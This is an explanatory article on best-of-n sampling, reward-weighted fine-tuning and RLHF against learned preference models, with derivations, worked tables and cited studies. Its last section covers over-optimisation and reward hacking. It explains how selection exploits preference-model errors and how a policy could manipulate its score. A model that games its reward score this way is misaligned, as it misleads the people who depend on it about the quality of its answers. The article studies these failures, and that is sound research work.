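# Best-of-n sampling and reward-weighted fine-tuning against a learned preference model, and how they differ from reinforcement learning

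## What is selected, what does the selecting, and what reinforcement learning does instead

Best-of-n sampling and reward-weighted fine-tuning are two ways to get answers that people approve of from a language model. In both, the language model writes several answers to one prompt, and a second model, which developers have trained on human judgements, scores each answer. Best-of-n sampling returns the answer with the highest score and leaves the language model unchanged. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, developers train the language model on its own answers, giving more weight to those with higher scores, so that it writes answers like them more often. A cruder version, filtered fine-tuning, trains the model only on the high-scoring answers.

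The better-known alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF uses the same kind of score, but it repeatedly updates the language model and draws new answers from the updated version.

### Policies and trajectories

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. The model therefore gives a probability to every possible output for any prompt. Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and write π(y|x) for the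 probability that the policy π gives to the output y after the prompt x. The starting model is also a policy. It generates the samples, and later change is measured from it.

A trajectory is one complete output, such as a chatbot's answer or the entire sequence of steps taken by an agent that runs searches and edits files. In classical reinforcement learning, the word covers a whole run of situations and actions, with a reward at each step. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, where the full response gets a single learned score and no environment provides rewards along the way. Because each trajectory gets one number, a developer can rank them.

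### The preference model

That number comes from a preference model, also called a reward model. It is trained on people's choices between texts, because people are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so the researchers had them pick the best of four texts instead. More commonly, a person chooses between two answers to the same prompt. To build the model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r.

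A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. The probability that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

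Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person picks A. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the gradient pushes the gap wider with a magnitude of 0.18. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient pushes the gap narrower with a magnitude of 0.82. In both cases, the magnitude equals the probability the model gave to the option the labeller did not pick.

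Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same probability and loss. Pairwise data can identify only differences in score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same main title as Lambert's book. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. Because the labeller always compares answers to the same prompt, the loss does not set a common zero across prompts, and a score of 3 on a tax question may not mean the same quality as a score of 3 on a poem.

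The unit of the scores is not much better defined. Under the formula, a gap of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a labeller picks the higher-scoring answer. Those odds describe how reliably people prefer that answer, not how much better it is, since everyone may agree about a trivial improvement. Once a team has rescaled the scores, a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to those odds.

Stiennon and colleagues trained preference models on Reddit posts and then tested them on news summaries. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model had little room to improve on this measure. Another test showed a bias towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries, and when an edit also shortened the text, the model scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of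 cases, against 76.4% for a separate group of human judges. The preference model's score is thus a proxy for true quality and can differ from it. Selecting too hard on the proxy can lower true quality, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### KL divergence

Any method that favours high scorers shifts probability from some outputs to others. Researchers measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output they take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and then they average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

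KL(π, ρ) = sum over y of π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ is the starting model and π the new policy. With natural logarithms the result is in units called nats.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. For a policy that always answered "yes", it would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the starting model had given "yes" a probability of only 0.01, the divergence of that same policy would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The divergence is large when a policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave.

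The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. It also depends on the order in which they are compared. In the first example, measuring from the starting model to the new policy gives 0.51 nats, not 0.37. The divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement.

### Two uses of selection

Best-of-n sampling happens while the model is in use:

1. Draw n outputs for the prompt from the starting model.
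2. Score each one with the preference model.
3. Return the output with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator pays to generate n outputs for every question. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers buy extra computation per answer.

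Filtered fine-tuning spends that computation in advance:

1. Collect a set of prompts, often the ones from earlier supervised training.
2. Draw several outputs for each prompt from the starting model.
3. Score them all and keep the best.
4. Train the starting model on the kept outputs, with the same loss that developers use for human-written demonstrations.

After fine-tuning, the model needs to generate only one output per prompt. Reward-weighted fine-tuning changes the third and fourth steps. It can keep every output, and it multiplies each output's training loss by a weight computed from its score.

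Keeping the best outputs can mean keeping the best for each prompt or the best overall. Lambert compares the two using an example with five prompts and four outputs for each. Keeping the top scorer for each prompt gives five training examples with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth. The second rule compares scores across prompts, but the pairwise loss doesn't calibrate them for that comparison. The rule may drop the fifth prompt because the model answers it badly, or only because the preference model gives that kind of prompt low scores. Picking a winner within each prompt avoids this problem, but it means training on a poor output when all four are poor.

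### The reinforcement learning loop

Selection works with whatever the starting model happened to write. In RLHF the source of the samples moves. One pass goes like this:

1. The current policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The preference model scores them.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty from each score, according to how far the policy has moved from the starting model on that output.
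4. It raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse.
5. The updated policy writes the next batch.

With the penalty, the reward that training maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where β sets how strict the penalty is. If an output scores 1.5 and the current policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, then with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3, and the output counts as 1.2. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

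Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the preference model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since their labellers judged only style. In some runs they set a target divergence and adjusted β, the penalty's coefficient, by at most 2% per update to reach it.

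Because the policy changes during reinforcement learning, the preference model can become outdated. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy whose preference model was trained only on the starting model's outputs with one whose preference model kept receiving fresh labels during training. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. On simpler style tasks, fresh labels made no difference.

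Two algorithms dominate the fourth step. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network, the value function, to estimate what score to expect. PPO raises or lowers each output's probability depending on whether its score beat the estimate. It also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which removes the gain from changing them a lot in a single update.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value function used in PPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's score with the group's average. Training makes outputs that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, while keeping PPO's clipping.

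Like best-of-n sampling, GRPO starts by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring them. Filtered fine-tuning then discards the low-scoring responses, while GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. Lambert describes this negative feedback as one difference between RLHF and ordinary supervised training, but says RLHF is also far more expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which used a value function and a preference model of the same size alongside the policy.

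### Where the methods came from

Weighting by reward is older than large language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) used it to teach robot arms the motor commands that move a hand along a path. They judged gradient methods too slow for learning on a live robot, and random search too likely to propose commands that no physical arm should execute. Building on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton, they added random noise to the arm's commands, turned the reward of each attempt into a positive weight, and refitted the controller by weighted regression. A simulated arm with three joints learned nearly the mathematically optimal commands after about two hours of training. An arm with seven joints followed its path almost as well after six hours, but its commands stayed further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal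 called the method reinforcement learning, and it kept sampling from the improved controller. However, because its weights are never negative, a bad attempt has little influence on the controller and never pushes it away from the commands that were tried.

Twelve years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied human preferences to language models, using PPO to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Training on 5,000 human choices was enough for labellers to prefer the tuned model's cheerful continuations of a text to the untuned model's 88% of the time, and its vividly descriptive ones 86% of the time. The summarisation models were trained on 60,000 choices and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check of accuracy.

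Stiennon and colleagues got better results by supervising their labellers more closely. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with PPO, beat the human reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They also used best-of-n sampling to study what happens as selection on a given measure becomes stronger. Summaries picked by ROUGE, an automatic count of the words shared with a reference summary, stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of human approval, than summaries picked by the preference models.

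OpenAI also used selection to train a commercial model, text-davinci-002. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the company's description of how it trained this model and text-davinci-003, both from the GPT-3 family. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This is filtered fine-tuning in which people score the samples instead of a learned preference model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 using PPO against preference models.

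*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, described training with demonstrations, a preference model and PPO, and many readers wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained this way. A post on the forum LessWrong even attributed the model's "mode collapse", its tendency to give nearly the same answer again and again, to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this after OpenAI published its description of the model's training. text-davinci-002 had not been trained with PPO, so PPO did not cause its mode collapse.

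### The name "rejection sampling"

Much of the literature calls these methods rejection sampling, but authors disagree about which one the term means. Stiennon and colleagues use "best-of-N rejection sampling" to mean drawing several summaries and keeping one, with no training afterwards. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean filtered fine-tuning.

In statistics, rejection sampling has a stricter meaning. It produces samples from a target distribution using draws from a different one. It accepts each draw with a probability equal to the draw's target probability divided by M times its drawing probability, where M is at least as large as the biggest ratio of target probability to drawing probability. In the yes-or-no example, let the target probabilities be 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and let the draws come from the starting model, which gives each answer 0.5. The biggest ratio is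 1.8. With M set to 1.8, the rule accepts every "yes" and, on average, one "no" in nine. About 50 "yes" answers and 5.6 "no" answers are then accepted from 100 draws, so 90% of the accepted answers are "yes", matching the target.

In rejection sampling, each draw passes or fails on its own, and the number of draws before one passes is random. Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of draws and selects the answer with the highest score, so an answer that scores 0.6 can be selected from a weak batch but not from a strong one. It also doesn't require anyone to specify a target distribution beforehand. The distribution of selected answers follows from the starting model, the preference model and n.

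## Drawing n answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling changes the probability of every answer a user might see, but leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The result is effectively a new policy, and a short calculation gives its exact probabilities.

### The probability of each answer

Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the starting model scores no higher than the answer y, and suppose that no two different answers have the same score. The selected answer scores no higher than y only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases in which all n draws score below y leaves the probability of y itself:

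P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F(z)^n

Here z is the answer with the next-lower score, and the second term is zero for the lowest-scoring answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any finite set of possible answers.

Take a prompt with four possible answers, listed from the lowest score to the highest, and let n be 4:

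| Answer | Starting probability | F | F^4 | Probability under best-of-4 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 3.7 |

Answer A, which was the most common, almost disappears. D has the highest score, but best-of-4 returns it only 19% of the time because it is usually not among the four draws. That rises to 56% with 16 draws and 96% with 64.

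Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. It can return an answer only if it has drawn it, and the chance that at least one of n draws produces a given answer is at most n times the chance that a single draw does. If the starting model gives some answer once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however highly the preference model scores it. This limit matters for rare harmful answers. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and over many updates a policy can come to give a rare answer most of the time.

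Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score or adding 100 to each would leave the table unchanged, so a preference model's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect which answer is chosen.

### Proxy win rate and KL divergence

Most prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, each with a tiny probability, so for convenience we can treat scores as continuous and describe an answer by its quantile u, the share of the starting model's outputs that score below it. A fresh sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n multiplies the probability density at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). At n = 4, an answer of median score becomes half as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the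 multiplier approaches 4 as u approaches 1.

Best-of-n beats a single output from the starting model with probability n/(n + 1). The comparison involves n + 1 outputs from the starting model, n of which go to best-of-n. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the single output wins with probability 1/(n + 1). This is a proxy win rate, because the preference model that selects the best-of-n answer also determines which answer wins.

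The KL divergence is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the multiplier. That logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among selected answers ln u averages −1/n, the value of the integral of n × u^(n−1) × ln u from 0 to 1. Substituting gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Proxy win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
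| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

When n is large, doubling it adds a little under 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 takes about 16 times as much compute, adds 2.7 nats, and raises the proxy win rate by 1.4 percentage points.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In the example with answers A to D, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.57 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The proxy win rate is 78%, also lower than the 80% its formula gives.

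The difference arises because a language model's outputs are discrete, so the same answer can come up twice in a batch, and the second copy adds no new option. Answer C, for example, covers every quantile from 0.80 to 0.95. The continuous formula would apply multipliers rising from 2.0 to 3.4 across that range, but C is a single answer, so all of it gets the average multiplier, 2.7. Averaging the multipliers in this way can only lower the divergence.

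If the top answer is fairly common, the formula's error grows without limit as n rises. At n = 1,000, the policy in the example returns D almost every time, so the true divergence has leveled off at ln 20, or 3.0 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

The formula is accurate when every answer is rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million and n is 64, that limit is 0.008 nats. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. In tests on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". For these cases, the researchers propose an estimator that uses the starting model's probability for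 the selected answer.

Researchers often compare methods by plotting win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Plots that use the formula overstate this divergence for best-of-n, so its true trade-off is at least as good as they show.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade-off

Another policy might win more often at the same KL divergence, and Gui and colleagues worked out which one wins most often. A policy's proxy win rate equals the average quantile of its outputs, so finding the best policy is the same problem as reinforcement learning with the quantile as the reward and a KL penalty. In the solution, the multiplier at quantile u is proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c sets how strongly the policy favors high-quantile outputs.

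Best-of-n uses a power of u where the optimal policy uses an exponential, but their win rates are almost the same. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%. The gap is largest at n = 2 and is always less than one percentage point. With continuous scores, no training method can beat best-of-n by a full percentage point on proxy win rate at equal KL divergence.

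The theorem assumes that the ranking is right. Gui and colleagues define the score as the true reward, and their experiments used an off-the-shelf preference model as that reward. An operator who selects with an imperfect preference model gets an almost optimal win rate according to that model, but the theorem doesn't account for the model's errors, which eventually lower true quality as n grows. KL divergence is also a rough measure of side effects. Gui and colleagues found that trained models with similar estimated divergences could differ widely in answer length.

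Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which this matters. A prompt has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the middle answer is only slightly better than the worst, and the top one is far better than both. At n = 4, best-of-n returns them with probabilities of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.19. The middle answer makes up half of the output because best-of-n ranks answers without regard to how far apart their scores are. The mean score is 0.24, at a divergence of 0.42 nats.

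A policy can instead multiply each starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the score, and rescale the results to sum to 1. The constant λ, called a temperature, sets how strongly scores count. With λ chosen to give the same divergence of 0.42 nats, this exponential policy returns the middle answer 19% of the time and the top one 34% of the time, and its mean score is 0.32. Its proxy win rate is 67%, compared with 72% for best-of-4. Best-of-n is close to optimal for winning comparisons but can be well short of optimal for achieving a high average score.

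### Soft best-of-n

The exponential policy is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, when λ equals the penalty's coefficient β. Soft best-of-n approximates this policy without any training. It draws and scores n outputs, as ordinary best-of-n does, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ).

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows each candidate's chance of selection at three temperatures:

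| λ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. At very high λ, it picks a candidate almost at random, which is the same as sampling once from the starting model.

With λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponential policy as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between them is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 0.5, 16 draws guarantee a divergence of at most 0.09 nats. At λ = 0.1, guaranteeing at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. A low temperature puts most of the probability on the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare, and the sampler cannot return an answer it has not drawn.

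Raising n keeps moving ordinary best-of-n further from the starting model, rather than towards a fixed policy (Faria and Smith, 2025, *Sample, Don't Search*). Faria and Smith derive a rough match between best-of-n and the exponential policy, on the strong assumption that scores follow a mixture of bell curves with one dominant curve. For a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the matching β is 0.62 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,000, so raising n from 16 to 1,000 is roughly like halving the KL penalty.

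Soft best-of-n lets the operator use more computation without favouring high scores ever more strongly, which is useful when the scores are unreliable. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that the softer rule reduces over-optimisation, most of all when the preference model is poor. The drawback is that the scale of the scores matters. If a team doubles all its scores, it must also double λ to keep the same behaviour.

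### Sampling temperature and variety

A language model's sampling temperature, which is separate from λ, controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.75 and 0.25. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so all n outputs are identical and best-of-n has no effect.

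The formulas for win rate and KL divergence compare the selected answers with the distribution the candidates were drawn from. At a temperature of 1, which Faria and Smith used in all their experiments, that distribution is the starting model itself. At any other temperature, the candidates' distribution already differs from the starting model before selection, and the formula for KL divergence doesn't include that difference. The formulas also don't show which temperature works best. A higher temperature gives more varied candidates, which makes an unusually good one more likely, but it also produces more errors, so the operator has to try several settings on the actual task.

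In the example with answers A to D, four draws contain only 2.4 different answers on average. Even differently worded answers help only if their scores differ. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. Halving the spread would reduce the gain from 16 draws to 0.88 of the original standard deviation, less than the gain from 4 draws at full spread.

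Choosing the best candidate for each part of an answer, instead of the best whole answer, is another way to get more from a given n. If an answer has ten independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, the best of four whole answers has 6.6 correct parts on average. Choosing the best of four attempts at each part raises that to 9.4 with the same amount of generated text. In real answers, the parts depend on one another, and the preference model must be able to score unfinished text. Even so, Beirami and colleagues say that choosing block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with n ten times smaller.

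### Cost, and when to stop

Best-of-n needs n generations and n scoring calls for each question. Generation usually takes more compute than scoring, because the model produces an answer token by token, while a preference model can read the finished text in one pass. The operator can generate the candidates in parallel so that the user need not wait much longer, but this takes more hardware. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical range of n at 4 to 128, and adds that matching the best trained models may take an n of 1,000 to 60,000.

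Their remedy is to abandon poor candidates early. In one test they generated 1,000 responses to a single prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The partial and final scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every response whose partial score was below that of the eventual winner would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. Nobody knows that threshold in advance, so the working method uses a simpler rule:

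1. Start far more responses than the GPU's memory could hold if all of them ran to the end.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses and drop a fixed fraction of the lowest.
3. Continue with the rest, and repeat until they are complete.

On the AlpacaFarm prompts, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the scores that this method reached on one GPU in similar time. The method can discard an answer that starts badly but ends well. It also relies on the preference model's scores for incomplete text, although developers normally train such models on complete responses.

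Operators can also vary the number of draws from prompt to prompt. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) trains a model to estimate the probability that it cannot produce a better response than the one it has, and draws more samples only where they are likely to help. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats the decision as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open each box and decides when to stop and keep the best prize found. Its stopping rule estimates the spread of scores as the draws come in. On AlpacaFarm and a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, it matched the scores of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations. Because it draws answers one at a time, a rule like this can take longer than generating them all at once.

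A simpler policy keeps drawing until an answer scores above a fixed threshold. If one draw in four passes, this takes four draws on average and, by the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, has a proxy win rate of 87.5%, against 80% for best-of-4. However, its KL divergence is 1.39 nats, more than double that of best-of-4. Best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time with nearly the same divergence, 1.40 nats. The threshold policy therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but a lower one for the same divergence. Because scores may not be comparable across prompts, a threshold that nearly every answer to one prompt passes may be too high for any answer to another, and the sampler would then keep drawing until the operator's budget ran out.

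## Why more selection eventually makes answers worse

In best-of-n sampling, an answer can win because it is good or because the preference model overrates it. As n grows, large overestimates decide the winner more often. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates an item's value, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner overpays.

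The winning answer is therefore usually worse than its score suggests. It may also be worse than the answer a smaller n would have returned, depending on the kinds of errors the preference model makes.

### Random noise and misjudged outputs

Suppose that each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, that the error averages zero and has nothing to do with quality, and that both follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that answers with a proxy score of s then have an average quality of

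m + (s − m) × V / (V + W)

where m is the average quality of all answers, V is the variance of quality and W is the variance of the errors. If V and W are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average. A noisier preference model makes the fraction smaller but never negative. Raising n still improves the answers, though by less than the scores suggest.

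Other errors follow a pattern. Developers train preference models on fairly ordinary outputs, and the models can be badly wrong about unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the preference model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

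The table below compares three imaginary preference models. The first makes no errors. The second adds random noise with the same variance as true quality. The third scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but always ranks the remaining one first, even though that answer's true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. Each entry is the average true quality of the selected answer, in standard deviations above an average ordinary answer.

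| n | No errors | Random noise | One answer in 1,000 misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.71 |

The third model misjudges at least one answer in 1.6% of batches of 16 and 63% of batches of 1,000, and it always selects a misjudged answer when there is one. It gives better results than the noisy model up to n = 64, but at n = 1,000 its answers are worse than a random draw. It would still rank 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so accuracy on random pairs is a poor guide to how a preference model will perform under strong selection.

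Gao and colleagues connect these errors to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, the effect of noise is "regressional" and the effect of failures on unusual outputs is "extremal". In the "causal" kind, the preference model rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length can produce long answers that aren't informative. In the "adversarial" kind, the policy manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

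### Heavy-tailed errors

The result about noise assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the errors either follow one too or are very small. With other kinds of error, noise alone can undo the gain from selection. Whether it does depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. On a bell curve, an error above 5 standard deviations occurs about once in 3.5 million outputs, and one above 10 practically never occurs. In a heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of an error may make it only four or eight times rarer.

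Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Answers with a proxy score of 3 then have an average quality of about 1.0, compared with 0.4 for answers that score 10 and 0.2 for those that score 20. An error of 10 is rare, but a quality of 10 is practically impossible, so a score of 10 almost always means a large error. As n grows, the selected answer's average quality rises at first and then falls back towards that of a randomly chosen answer.

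Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), cited by Khalaf and colleagues, showed that RLHF can still over-optimise when the mismatch between proxy and true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t², the starting model produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises the average proxy score by at least 100 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.13 nats. A policy that produces errors above one million 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 points at a divergence of 0.02 nats. The score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, and if the errors are unrelated to quality, the answers get no better.

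If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.13 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.51. Capping the proxy score also limits the damage, because a policy can't score above the cap. Best-of-n can't shift probability as far as these policies do. With n = 1,000, it would return the one-in-100-million output at most once in 100,000 answers.

### Measuring the rise and fall

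To see over-optimisation clearly, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" preference model, which defined true quality for the purposes of the experiment. They then trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. The experiment went as follows:

1. They took GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations as starting models, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters.
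2. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. It always preferred the one to which it gave the higher score.
3. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
4. They selected answers with each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and had the gold model score the results.

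The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model's average gold score is set to zero, the gold score of the selected answers is approximately

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy model, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy model's failures on unusual outputs. Noise lowers a, so the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score.

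Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula by trying different curves on data with n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, so it might fit only those data. They therefore tested it with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores accurately. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

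For an illustration of the best-of-n curve, let a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. By the KL formula for best-of-n, that corresponds to an n of about 147. The gold score at the peak is a²/(4b) = 1. (A caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
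|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score changes slowly with n near its peak because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 64 draws to 147 improves the score by about 1%, and going from 147 to 1,000 lowers it by about 5%. Choosing too large an n in this range therefore wastes a lot of computation but loses little quality. The location of the peak depends heavily on the proxy model. If b were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 draws to about 1,400.

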